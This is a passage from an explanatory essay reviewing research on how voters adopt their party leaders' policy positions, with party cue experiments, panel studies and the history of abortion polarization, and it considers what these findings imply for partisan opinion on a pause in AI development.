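| Approve of Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan | 74% | 14% |
| Approve of Obama's handling of the economy | almost 80% | 11% |
| Say the economy is getting better | more than 60% | 9% |
| Say Romney sticks to his positions | 18% | almost 80% |

These patterns were absent among the 40% who didn't know where the parties stood on abortion. Lenz argues that the differences can only have arisen because people changed some of their opinions to match their vote. That is a little too strong, because three of the four questions ask people to judge a candidate, and those who chose Obama because of abortion might rate him well on everything else without adopting any of his policies. As with Zaller's 2008 survey, well-informed people may also have arrived at these combinations of opinions through their own reasoning.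 The difference on the economy question is harder to explain in these ways, since both groups were living in the same economy.

### Why following is easier than choosing

Lenz points out that before people can choose a candidate based on a policy, they have to learn about the policy, form their own opinion of it and find out where the candidates stand. If 60% of people managed each step, and managing one didn't help with the others, about 22% would manage all three. But a voter who already favours a leader only needs to learn the leader's position to adopt it.

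Levendusky also found, in panel data from 1992 to 1996, that people who recognized that the parties' leaders differed were more likely to bring their ideology and party into line, even after he accounted for education. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) distinguish two effects of learning where the party stands. It may lead people to form an opinion where they had none, and it may determine which opinion they form.

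Lenz doubts that most voters who follow a politician do so for the sensible reason that they know they share the party's general outlook. People adopted their favourite politician's position even when they knew little or nothing about that politician's wider ideology. Rune Slothuus, who led a Danish study of the question, thinks that parties inform their voters and that voters don't just obey. He gives this view in *When parties change their position, voters follow*, an article from Aarhus BSS, his university's school of business and social sciences. Both could be right, because a voter can learn a real argument from a politician without ever hearing the reply to it.

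### Voters do judge performance

Lenz applied the same before-and-after method to judgements of performance and found voters much less passive. When they thought that a president had strengthened the economy or won a war, they became more likely to support that president, or stayed supportive. Views of a politician's honesty and competence had a similar effect. Lenz's evidence on the economy includes the slumps before the 1980 and 1992 presidential elections and the boom before the 1996 election. But voters have short memories, and Lenz said that changes in people's finances over the six months before an election predicted their votes much better than changes over four years.

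So a president who opposes slowing AI would probably lose few votes over it, but could lose many if AI caused mass unemployment or a serious accident and voters blamed the government. Politicians know this, so they have a reason to care about the dangers of AI even if their supporters will accept whatever they say about a pause.

### When parties reverse their positions

Lenz mostly studied politicians whose positions stayed the same while voters learned about them. A sudden change of position is in some ways a better test, because existing supporters can't have chosen the party for a policy it didn't yet have. But parties seldom reverse their position on a major issue, and researchers usually start too late to survey voters before the change.

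Slothuus got round this by asking a representative panel of Danes about a range of possible welfare cuts before any party had suggested them. He expected parties to propose such cuts after the 2008 financial crisis, and they later proposed two of the ones he had asked about. First, the government cut the maximum period for unemployment benefits from four years to two, and the governing Liberal Party and the Danish People's Party both changed their positions to support it. Then, in his 2011 New Year speech, the Liberal prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

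Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, compared the supporters of these parties with similar people whose own party had not moved. They interviewed the panel five times, and less than two months separated the interviews before and after one of the reversals. On both issues, the parties' supporters immediately shifted their opinions by around 15 points relative to the comparison group, while voters for other parties kept theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the benefit cut rose from 0.57 to 0.71 among supporters of the two parties, and average support for ending the retirement scheme rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among Liberals.

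These figures are averages of how strongly people agreed, so a rise of 15 points doesn't mean that 15% of people changed sides. Everybody might have moved up by 0.15, or 30% might have gone from mild opposition (0.25) to mild support (0.75) while the rest stayed where they were. These two shifts would produce very different party gaps on a yes-or-no question.

The averages also started above the middle of the scale, so the parties were leading people in a direction many already leaned. Still, Slothuus and Bisgaard found that the parties also turned opponents of the cuts into supporters. They found few differences in how far supporters of the same party moved, whereas Zaller's model implies large differences by awareness. Perhaps the reversals were so prominent that almost everybody heard about them. Zaller's worry about anticipation applies here too, since Rasmussen may have made the proposal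 because he expected Liberal voters to accept it.

The Danish interviews were close enough together to show that opinion moved quickly, but a New Zealand panel with interviews three years apart shows only that it moved. Nicole Satherley and colleagues (2018) used questions about changing the national flag that a long-running survey happened to include in 2013, before the government announced a referendum, and again in 2016. In between, John Key, prime minister and leader of the centre-right National Party, campaigned for a new flag, and Andrew Little, leader of the centre-left Labour Party, opposed it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*, 30.5% of National voters and 27.5% of Labour voters moved towards their leader's position.

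Some of that movement would have happened anyway. People could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a change from "no" to "unsure" counts as moving towards Key. As Converse showed, many people give different answers to the same question a few years apart. Comparing strong and weak supporters mostly solves this problem, because random changes should be about as common in both groups. Among people who had opposed a new flag, strong supporters of the National Party were more than three times as likely to come round to it as people with little liking for the party. Strong supporters who already agreed with their party were also less likely to move away from its position. A flag has few practical consequences and no obvious place in either party's programme. An AI pause is similar before party leaders take it up, although voters may come to see much more at stake in AI.

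### Voters who change party

If voters take their views from their party, people who change party should adopt the new party's views. Guntermann (2019), in *Do Voters Change Their Policy Preferences When They Change Parties?*, tested this on Canadians who left the Liberal Party between 2004 and 2008, when it was losing support more because of a corruption scandal than because of policy. A panel survey had interviewed the same people around four elections, so Guntermann could compare their views just after they switched with their views at the next election.

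The 143 people who switched from the Liberals to the Conservatives later placed themselves 0.07 further to the right, on a left-right scale from 0 to 1, than otherwise similar people who stayed with the Liberals. Across nine policy questions, they became more conservative by about a fifth of one question. Those who switched to the New Democrats, a party to the left of the Liberals, showed no clear shift, but there were fewer than 90 of them, so a modest shift would have been hard to detect.

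Guntermann takes this as strong evidence of following, but the paper is an early draft and its result is weaker for policy than for ideology. When they switched, the new Conservatives were already more conservative than loyal Liberals by 0.56 of a policy question, which suggests that policy had helped some of them choose. Under Guntermann's model, that gap would shrink to about 0.34 by the next election, because earlier answers only partly predict later ones. Adding the 0.22 that he attributes to the switch brings it back to 0.56. So the two groups were about as far apart on policy as before, allowing for some difference in who answered each survey. The gap on the left-right scale, however, grew from about 0.02 to about 0.08. These voters seem to have changed how they described themselves more than what they wanted the government to do.

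### Which side polarizes first

Robin Best and Mert Moral asked a similar question about whole countries. They used 174 election surveys from 19 democracies between 1971 and 2019 to see whether parties or citizens moved apart first. It was mostly the parties, according to Binghamton University's *Parties lead and voters follow*. Engaged, well-informed citizens were the most likely to polarize afterwards and the quickest to do so, as Zaller's model predicts. Best had expected to find more cases of parties responding to their voters.

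Politicians can polarize before voters do without being the cause. A recession or a wave of immigration could polarize both, with politicians reacting sooner because politics is their job. Bischof and Wagner, in *Do Voters Polarize When Radical Parties Enter Parliament?*, looked at a shorter period by following a panel of Dutch voters through the 2002 election, when a radical-right party first entered parliament. Voters on both sides moved towards the extremes right after the election. Bischof and Wagner attribute this partly to the new party making radical views respectable and partly to a backlash against it. But even this short period included another possible cause, the murder of the party's leader, Pim Fortuyn, by an activist nine days before the election.

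### Evidence that voters choose

Other scholars have criticized Lenz's work, and *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019) re-examines it while crediting him with an original design. Even if equal numbers of voters chose leaders and followed them, his test would detect the following more easily, because people's answers about policy fluctuate more than their party loyalties do. A policy view recorded in a first interview is therefore a poor measure of what a person thinks and a poor predictor of what they do later, while a recorded vote or party loyalty is a much better measure.

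Campaigns may also be the wrong time to look for voters who choose a candidate on policy. Lenz accepts that some voters care deeply about policy, but says they seem to decide how to vote before the campaign begins. A panel that starts a few months before an election will miss that decision. He also suggests that people who first learn the parties' positions during a campaign may not care about policy. If so, these learners are the clearest group to study but also the least likely to choose a candidate on the issues. Lenz thought the 2012 election might be different, because voters who did care about policy had something new to learn.

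Carsey and Layman's study avoids part of this problem. The figures below are for people who cared about an issue and knew how the parties differed on it, the group most likely to change party over it. Each figure is a standardized effect, meaning how far party identification or position on the issue moved, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation difference in the other at the previous interview.

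| | Effect of party on view | Effect of view on party |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Government services | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 0.16 | 0.14 |

On abortion and aid to Black Americans, people's party and their position on the issue influenced each other almost equally. On government services, party influenced position more than three times as strongly as position influenced party, even among people who said the issue mattered to them.

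Highton and Kam report these figures in *The Long-Term Dynamics of Partisanship and Issue Orientations* (2011), and think that such short panels may exaggerate the influence of party. The interviews all took place around national elections, including the one in 1994 when Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, so party loyalty may have been on people's minds more than usual. Highton and Kam used a panel that ran from 1973 to 1997, corrected for random error in the answers and considered several issues together. They found that people's party shaped their views on issues between 1973 and 1982, but that the influence ran the other way between 1982 and 1997.

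Highton and Kam suggest that the political setting determines the direction of influence between party and views. In quiet times, people adopt their party's positions. When an issue becomes especially important to them, as cultural issues did for many Americans in the 1980s and 1990s, some change party over it. Zingher (2018), for example, argues that as the parties' leaders polarized, many moderate and conservative white voters left the Democrats for the Republicans because the Republicans were closer to their views. However, Highton and Kam's second period lasted fifteen years, with no measurements in between to show what changed first. A person might have adopted a favourite politician's position on abortion in 1984, come to hold it sincerely and left the party over it in 1992.

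### When voters follow and when they leave

Most of these results are compatible if one accounts for how settled people's views are. Michael Tesler argues in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) that when an issue gets attention, people with firm opinions on it give those opinions more weight in judging politicians, while people with loose opinions change them to fit what they already believe. Investment accounts for Social Security were a technical proposal that few voters had thought about before 2000, and people adjusted their opinions to match their candidate's. Many Americans had firm views on abortion, and some changed party over it.

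The length of a study also matters, because a voter can adopt a leader's position within weeks, as the Danish panel showed, but leaving a party takes longer and usually more than one grievance. Lenz tracked people over months and found mostly voters who adopted their leader's position, while Highton and Kam tracked people over decades and found many who had switched parties.

It is less clear that caring about an issue makes the difference. Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, examined US election surveys from 1980 to 2008 and concluded that the importance people say they attach to an issue plays an "insignificant role" in how they vote. That is in tension with Carsey and Layman, though voting for a candidate differs from belonging to a party, and people may be bad at reporting what matters to them. How firmly people hold a view may be a better guide than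 how important they call it, and researchers can measure firmness by asking the same question twice.

By that standard, most opinions about an AI pause are probably loosely held, because the policy is new and few voters have had to defend a view of it. If party leaders split over a pause, most voters will probably follow their own party's leader at first, and a smaller number will change party over the following years. The policy's existing popularity could slow the shift in opinion. In *Putting partisan influence into political context*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two Finnish reforms, one popular and one unpopular, and treat the effect of a party cue as dependent on both the policy's initial popularity and voters' attachment to their party. But the Danish retirement scheme was popular too, and Liberal voters still moved toward their prime minister's position when he proposed abolishing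 it.

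## What experiments show about the size of party cue effects

Panel studies such as Lenz's can show voters moving towards their party's position, but a party's announcement always reaches them along with other news. Experimenters separate the two by controlling who hears the announcement. In the standard design, a survey describes a policy to all respondents and tells a random half that a party or leader backs it. The two halves should otherwise be alike, so any difference in support, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the cue.

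Suppose 500 Republicans read a description of a policy, and 40% support it. Another 500 read the same description and also learn that Republican leaders back the policy, and 48% support it. The cue effect is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points for groups of this size, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 2 to 14 points. If the same announcement lowered support among Democrats by 8 points, the party gap would change by 16 points.

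Many researchers measure support on a scale rather than as a yes or no, as they did for the Danish welfare reforms. An 8-point rise on such a scale doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

The comparison measures the cue's full effect only if people in the group without the cue don't already know where the parties stand. If half of them know and have already adopted their party's position, the experiment will find only about half of that effect. Experiments on famous disputes therefore tend to understate how much leaders have influenced opinion, and obscure or invented policies give a more accurate measure.

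Survey experiments also leave out much of politics. People usually read the cue once, often without a reply from the other side, and give their opinion within a few minutes. Most of the evidence comes from people answering alone, without talking it over with anybody. In *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* (2021), Santoro, Assaf and colleagues tried to include discussion by studying how 358 members of 30 student organizations received and shared politicians' messages.

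### Does the party outweigh the policy?

One of the oldest and most striking results comes from *Party over Policy* (2003), in which the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative university students to judge one of two welfare plans. The generous plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, along with full medical insurance and other help. The harsh one paid $250 a month and ended after eighteen months. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen added that nearly all of one party in Congress supported the plan and nearly all of the other opposed it, the plan's contents hardly mattered. Students backed whatever their own side backed, but believed that the contents had persuaded them.

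Cohen's participants were small groups of students with clear political leanings, and the cue described almost complete unity within each party. John Bullock got a different result in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). He gave people detailed news articles about proposed changes to health care for the poor, and varied both the direction of the changes and the parties' positions. The policy itself affected opinions at least as much as the cues did, and the cues did not stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock concluded that voters can use information about a policy when they are given it, not that they are usually well informed.

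How far apart the parties appear to be may explain part of the difference. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave Americans strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and about legal status for immigrants who had arrived as children. People who were told nothing about the parties, or that the parties were not far apart, tended to favour the side with the stronger argument. Those who were told that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument, and felt more confident in their opinions.

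Kevin Mullinix studied polarization and personal stakes together in a 2016 experiment on tax cuts and an education bill. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which reuses his data, party endorsements, polarization and whether the proposal would affect the participant all influenced support for it and ratings of the arguments. A party split could therefore both provide the cue and make people more likely to rely on it.

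### Leaders who depart from their party

In most of these experiments a party takes the side that voters would expect, which makes loyalty hard to separate from ideology. Researchers could separate the two by using Donald Trump as the cue, because he had publicly taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked people about ten policies. They told some people that Trump supported the liberal position, told others that he supported the conservative one, and didn't mention him to the rest. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told Trump supported. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives moved the most. If "conservative" had described a set of policy views, the people who used that label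 should have resisted the liberal cue.

A president who breaks with the party's usual position may also face opposition from the party's members of Congress. *Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do* (Agadjanian 2020) reports an experiment on this with nearly 2,500 Americans in early 2018. Republicans read about an invented liberal bill on infrastructure, and Democrats read about an invented conservative bill on free trade. Half of each group learned that their leader, Trump or Barack Obama, endorsed the bill. In each half, some also read that their party's members of Congress opposed the bill, some read extra details that made it less attractive, and some read neither.

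Trump and Obama both raised support when nobody contradicted them. Opposition from Republicans in Congress barely changed Trump's influence, while opposition from Democrats in Congress reduced Obama's but left it sizeable. With twelve groups averaging about 200 people each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest weakening of Trump's influence. It also compared a famous individual with an unnamed group, and opposition from a well-known senator might have had more effect. *Experiment shows Republicans' fealty to Trump overrides their desire for stimulus money* (Loepp and Kelly, 2021) again found Trump's supporters loyal to him, this time on pandemic relief payments, over which he disagreed with Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate.

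### The usual size of the effect

Experiments with larger and more varied samples mostly find much smaller effects than Cohen's. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison 2021) reports three experiments, run between November 2018 and April 2019 with 5,055 Democrats and Republicans. One was about moving air traffic control from a government agency to a private non-profit, and the others were about replacing sales taxes with income taxes, or the reverse. People who learned that their party supported the change and the other party opposed it were about 8 points more favourable on a 100-point scale than people who didn't know the parties' positions.

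Tappin and Hewitt's *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* found an average effect of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 8% of the scale's six-point length. They chose five issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects, and their cue showed Trump's and Obama's positions with photographs of both men. The effect might therefore be smaller on a typical American issue.

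Hertz (2021) repeated an experiment in which people name the federal minimum wage they prefer. Participants wanted 22 cents more for every extra dollar their party's leader supported. Cues on national security spending and on an infrastructure bill had no statistically significant effect in the study.

Party labels sometimes have almost no effect on whether people agree with a statement. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) describes a survey that showed people political statements with or without the speaker's supposed party, and agreement was nearly the same either way. Each label matched the party whose statements the researchers were using, so many readers may have guessed the speaker's side from the words alone.

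Differences between issues account for much of this spread. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, reanalyzed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. The effects of party cues plausibly varied between one-third and two-thirds as much across issues as across published studies. Researchers may therefore disagree about how powerful parties are partly because they asked about different policies.

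Party cue effects vary across issues, so the average is a poor guide to any single new issue. For example, if the average effect were 8 points and effects on different issues followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, about one issue in six would have an effect below 4 points and another one in six an effect above 12. An experiment on one policy, however large, can't show what the effect would be on a different policy.

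The size of cue effects varies between issues partly because voters' existing opinions do. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue that cue effects on foreign policy depend on how opinion was distributed before the cue. If 90% of a party's voters already favour a policy, a leader's endorsement can raise support by at most 10 points, but a leader who opposes it has far more voters to move.

### How long the effect lasts

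Tappin and Hewitt surveyed the same people twice, three days apart, and found that about 48% of the original party cue effect remained in the second survey. Critics of survey experiments have long suspected that such effects vanish when the survey ends. In total, 773 people answered both surveys. To check whether people were just repeating answers they remembered, the researchers did not ask a randomly chosen group for their opinions in the first survey. The effect lasted at least as well in that group.

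Alexander Coppock, by contrast, repeated an older party cue experiment and found that an initial effect of 0.13 standard deviations had disappeared after ten days. The two results may not conflict. If the effect halves every three days, about a tenth of it remains after ten, or 0.013 standard deviations in Coppock's case, which is too small to detect. Effects faded more slowly in Coppock's work with two colleagues on newspaper opinion articles, where about half of the initial change in attitudes remained after a month. The effects of arguments may therefore last longer than those of party cues, though cues may move more people at first.

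Outside an experiment, voters can hear the same cue many times. If each hearing added 8 points and half of the accumulated effect faded in the three days before the next, the total would climb towards 16 points. But Tappin and Hewitt's estimate of the share that survives three days ranges from 10% to 84%, so that total could instead approach anything from about 9 to 50 points. The upper figure is surely too high, since a person who already knows the president's position learns little from hearing it again, but survey experiments can't rule out an accumulated effect several times that of a single cue.

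### Evidence from outside surveys

David Broockman and Daniel Butler used real letters instead of cues in a survey. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), US state legislators sent their constituents official letters whose contents the researchers randomly varied. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue with extensive arguments, and some gave hardly any justification. Interviewers later telephoned the constituents for what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Voters often adopted the position in the letter, and longer justifications made no clear difference. Voters who had disagreed with the legislator's position did not think less of them for holding it.

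This is good evidence that politicians can change opinions outside a questionnaire. It isn't a pure test of party cues, because the letters came from each voter's own representative, who could belong to either party, and no opponent replied.

Party cues may have less effect in ordinary news coverage than in a letter. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) tested cues as they appear in real news stories and found that most people barely changed their policy views. A reporter may mention a party's position in the sixth paragraph, while an experimenter puts it in a headline or beside the question.

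Voters are much more likely to notice a president's sudden announcement. Agadjanian gives the example of Trump's order in December 2018 for American troops to leave Syria. That April, 31% of Republicans had supported a withdrawal and 35% had opposed it. Within days of the order, 55% supported it and 28% opposed it. After most Republican senators had criticized the decision for a month, 56% supported it and 27% opposed it.

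Support rose by 24 points, three times the usual effect in an experiment, but opposition fell by only 7, so the other 17 points came, on net, from people who had been unsure. The polls also have no comparison group. Trump had declared victory over the Islamic State group when he gave the order, so some Republicans may have decided the troops had finished their job. Despite these limits, the Syrian case and the shift of about 15 points on Danish welfare suggest that a prominent leader can move supporters further than a single sentence in a survey does.

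### Information about the policy

Bullock's result suggests that people rely less on party cues when they know more about a policy, but it doesn't show whether the facts or the effort of thinking about them makes the difference. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tried to separate the two in two large experiments with American adults. They gave some people factual details about a policy and put others in conditions designed to make them think harder. The details weakened the influence of party cues, but thinking harder did not.

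The effect of policy details on party cues probably depends on what the details reveal. In an experiment described in an LSE (2019) article, Democrats would follow their party whether it backed sales taxes or income taxes, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. That fact connected an unfamiliar tax question to something Democrats already cared about. Party cues also had less influence on a policy whose ideological direction was obvious from the start.

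In Agadjanian's experiment, by contrast, details about an infrastructure bill's high public spending and the large role it gave the federal government did not make Republicans less inclined to follow Trump, even if they disliked big government. Yet the same details lowered conservatives' support for the bill when Trump's endorsement was absent. Information can therefore make a policy less popular without making the leader less influential. Tappin and McKay's experiments test more directly whether information weakens cues in general, but a well-known leader may be an exception.

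Even when information weakens a cue, voters may not be using that information to judge the policy on its merits. In the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), an account of Tappin and McKay's work, the researchers note that some people may search the details for new signs of what their social group would think. For example, a Republican who reads that a bill creates a federal agency also learns something about how other Republicans will probably see it.

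### Signs that somebody bought the position

Robison mainly wanted to know what happens when voters suspect their party's motives. A third version of each survey gave the party's position and added that interest groups had lobbied for it or that companies set to benefit had donated to the party's legislators. It quoted an analyst who called the donations "a huge down payment". Robison later ran a fourth experiment, with 1,027 people in September 2020. The table shows the rise in support, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who saw no party cue.

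| | Party cue alone | Party cue with lobbying claim |
|---|---|---|
| All four experiments | 8 | 4 |
| Tax change typical of the party | 9 | 6 |
| Tax change unusual for the party | 10 | 4 |
| September 2020 experiment alone | 12 | 10 |

On average, the claim cut the cue effect in half. In the 2020 experiment, though, the difference between 12 and 10 was too small to distinguish from chance. Robison suggests that people were more willing to defend their own side during a presidential campaign, or had firmer views on taxes by then. If the first explanation is right, accusations about donors would have the least effect during campaigns, when politicians make them most often.

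Who had done the lobbying made surprisingly little difference. Republicans trust companies more than Democrats do, yet a claim that companies had lobbied the party cut the cue effect among Republicans by 12 points, compared with 8 points when the claim was about labour unions. Among Democrats, the claim about unions cut it by 5 points. People who read the lobbying claim also expected almost as much good from the tax change as people who read the party cue alone. They seem to have objected more to how the party reached its position than to the position itself.

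The same experiments allow a rough comparison of the effects of party cues and policy content. Across the three tax experiments, people gave about 6 points more support to a change typical of their party than to an unusual one, while the party cue changed support by about 9 points. In the September 2020 survey, the type of tax change had a slightly larger effect than the cue (14 points compared with 12). Cohen, by contrast, found that party labels removed the effect of policy content.

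A Republican leader who opposed an AI pause could be accused of serving technology companies, and a Democratic leader who supported one could be accused of serving wealthy donors to AI safety groups. Robison's results suggest that such accusations would slow sorting by party if voters heard them about their own party's leader, but many voters would hear them mostly about the other party's leader.

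### Arguments against the leader

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether party loyalty makes a good argument less persuasive to people who know that their leader disagrees with it. They used 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some participants read a message, some learned that Trump or Joe Biden took the opposite view, some got both and some got neither.

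Suppose an argument by itself raises support for a policy by 5 points, and a leader's opposition by itself lowers it by 8. People who receive both should end up 8 points lower if loyalty blocks the argument, but only 3 points lower if they take account of both. The results matched the second pattern. Leaders' cues often had more influence than the messages, but the messages worked just as well on people who had seen a contrary cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data and reached the same conclusion in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

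The result doesn't fit easily with Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, who found that polarization made arguments matter less. Their earlier experiment described the two parties as far apart and had them compete directly, while the later one usually tested a single message against a leader's position stated without reasons. A real leader would also give reasons, and friendly commentators would attack the opposing argument. Rand concludes in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that arguments can still change minds "even if only a little bit at a time". But the later experiment covered 24 issues and the earlier one only two, which matters a lot because effects vary so much.

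An argument that persuades both parties equally would leave the gap between them unchanged, for example if a report about AI risk raised support for a pause by 5 points in each party.

### Why voters respond to cues

Researchers have four main explanations for cue-taking, which make different predictions about when cues should work best.

| Explanation | Cues should have more effect when | Cues should have less effect when |
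|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for the uninformed | people know little about a policy or give it little thought | people have details or think hard |
| Loyalty to a group | people are strongly attached to their party and the parties are in open conflict | party feels less important to them |
| Inference from a trusted source | people believe the leader shares their aims and have little other evidence | people have reason to doubt the leader's motives |
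| Dislike of the other party | its leaders back the policy and people dislike them strongly | people have no strong feelings about the other party |

The evidence supports half of the shortcut explanation's predictions. Information weakens the effect of cues, as the explanation predicts, and Barber and Pope's less knowledgeable respondents followed Trump more readily. But if people used cues to save effort, those whom Tappin and McKay induced to think harder should have relied on them less, and they didn't. People seem to lack facts about the policy rather than the will to think about it.

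Group loyalty explains why strong partisans move more than weak ones, and why talk of polarized parties increases the effect. It also fits two experiments with 1,023 Americans in August 2016, on a Pacific trade agreement and on school standards. Good Authority's *How worried are you about an impending trade war* argues that people pick up their party's norms from ordinary fellow supporters as well as from politicians. Ordinary Republicans have no special knowledge of trade, so people probably don't treat their views as expert advice. However, the strong version of the loyalty explanation implies that people should dismiss lobbying claims about their own party and resist arguments against its leader, and in most of the evidence they do neither.

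Inference from a trusted source accounts for both of those results. A voter who generally agrees with a leader can reasonably treat the leader's position as one piece of evidence and an argument as another, and give the position less weight when someone appears to have paid for it. This explanation has trouble with the details of Robison's experiments. It predicts that a Democrat who trusts unions would be reassured to learn that unions lobbied for a policy, and that a tax change typical of the party would arouse less suspicion than an unusual one. But the lobbying claim reduced cue-taking in all these cases. Robison therefore prefers the idea that people are "wary cooperators", willing to go along with their group but always alert to leaders who are using it for their own benefit.

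Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, compared immigration speeches by Obama and Trump with recordings of an actor reading the same words. In some conditions, the presidents changed listeners' beliefs more than the actor did. Either loyalty or trust could produce this extra effect, and the two are hard to separate because people mostly trust their own group's leaders.

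*Affect or Ideology* (Fuller, de la Cerda and Rametta, 2023), an early working paper based on a survey of 3,098 American adults, provides good support for dislike of the other party as an explanation of party cue effects. Participants read about bills on the minimum wage, the border protection budget and farm subsidies, each of which would raise the amount in question. The survey randomly attributed each bill to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan group. Learning that the other party had proposed a bill generally changed support by more than learning that one's own party had. The reaction was strongest among people who felt much warmer towards their own party than the other one, while ideology made little difference. Neither did political interest or knowledge, contrary to what Zaller's model would suggest.

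In other experiments, people also move towards the opposing party's position. In Hertz's study, people's preferred minimum wage rose by 22 cents for each extra dollar that either party's leader wanted. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that people who know their own party's view, and who judge a policy on a continuous scale, also take account of the other party's position. If both leaders influence everyone equally, their disagreement doesn't widen the gap between the parties' voters.

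The form of the question may explain the conflict. A person who has to name a wage may treat any figure as a hint about what is reasonable, even one from a politician they dislike. A person judging "a Republican bill" can only say how much they favour it, and may express dislike of Republicans by favouring it less. Voters could face either kind of question about an AI pause. A debate over whether to have one at all would encourage them to take sides, while a debate over whether it should last three months or a year might bring the parties' supporters closer together.

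## How fast opinion divided after earlier party splits

Survey experiments measure the effect of a single cue over minutes or days. To learn how long a whole electorate takes to divide, researchers have to compare polls from before and after leaders took sides on past issues. Democrats and Republicans took a generation to divide on abortion, about a decade on climate change, under two years on free trade and only weeks on Covid-19.

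These speeds are rough estimates. Leaders seldom split on a particular day, so choosing the starting date is partly a judgement. Only polls that repeat a question word for word allow a fair comparison. Pollsters also tend to start asking about an issue once it has become controversial, when part of the gap between the parties may already have opened.

### Abortion

Neither party had a clear position on abortion when the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The Republican first lady Betty Ford praised the decision, while Joe Biden, then a new Democratic senator, thought it went too far, according to RTÉ's *How abortion became a divisive issue in US politics*.

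In *Abortion*, Adams (1997) examined 176 House and Senate votes between 1973 and 1994 to find out when the leaders split. Until 1979, Republican senators divided over abortion in about the same proportions as Democrats in the House. The parties then moved apart, and by 1994 more than 80% of Democrats in Congress were voting for abortion rights and a similar share of Republicans against, a difference of 65 points. The difference was about half as large in 1983, when 64% of the Republicans and 33% of the Democrats who voted in the Senate supported a constitutional amendment to overturn *Roe*.

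Congress changed slowly because hardly any members changed their minds on abortion. Most voted the same way on it more than 90% of the time over their careers, and Adams found at most a couple who might have switched. He thinks the parties changed mainly through turnover, with candidates who matched their party's activists slightly more likely to win. If half of a party's members support abortion rights, 15% leave at each election, and 80% of their replacements are supporters, one election raises the share of supporters to only 54.5%. After eight elections, or sixteen years, it is about 72%.

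Voters were slower still. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, asks whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion for any reason. RTÉ gives these results:

| Year | Democrats saying yes | Republicans saying yes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 35% | 39% | −4 points |
| 1991 | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| About 2000 | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| 2016 | 56% | about 34% | about 22 points |
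| 2021 | 71% | about 34% | about 37 points |

A dozen years after the parties in Congress began to diverge on abortion, their voters were still only 4 points apart. Gallup's *Republicans', Dems' Abortion Views Grow More Polarized*, which uses a differently worded question, also dates the start of the change among voters to 1990. Educated people seem to have moved earlier, as Zaller's model would predict. Support for legal abortion fell sharply among college-educated Republicans in the 1980s, according to *How Abortion Became One of the Most Polarizing Issues in America*.

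The gap grew by about two-thirds of a point a year from 1977 to 2016, and then by about 3 points a year to 2021. Some of that late jump may come from the survey's move from mostly face-to-face to mostly online interviews during the pandemic. But other polls also show the gap still widening decades after the leaders split. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that in Pew's polls, the gap in support for keeping abortion legal in all or most cases grew from 24 points in 2007 to 48 in January 2026. Nearly all of the change was among Democrats, whose support rose from 63% to 84%, while Republicans' support fell from 39% to 36%.

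People divide by party more over a label than over a policy. In Gallup's polls, 58% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans called themselves "pro-choice" in 1995, based on the changes reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Abortion Became Significantly More Partisan In Past Few Decades, New Poll Shows* (2026). By May 2026 the figures were 81% and 17%, according to Hogenboom-Jones's *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (2026). The gap was then 64 points, compared with 48 on Pew's question about the law.

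Republican voters were on average slightly more in favour of abortion rights than Democratic voters until the late 1980s, so Republican politicians who turned against abortion before then can't have been copying them. Adams also found that years with larger shifts in Congress tended to be years with larger shifts among voters, even after he removed the upward trend in both (a correlation of 0.40). But he had only about twenty yearly observations, some of which he had to fill in. Activists may have moved first. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly enlisted evangelical churches in the 1970s, and the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest evangelical denomination, reversed its position in 1980 and opposed abortion.

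### How many people changed party over abortion

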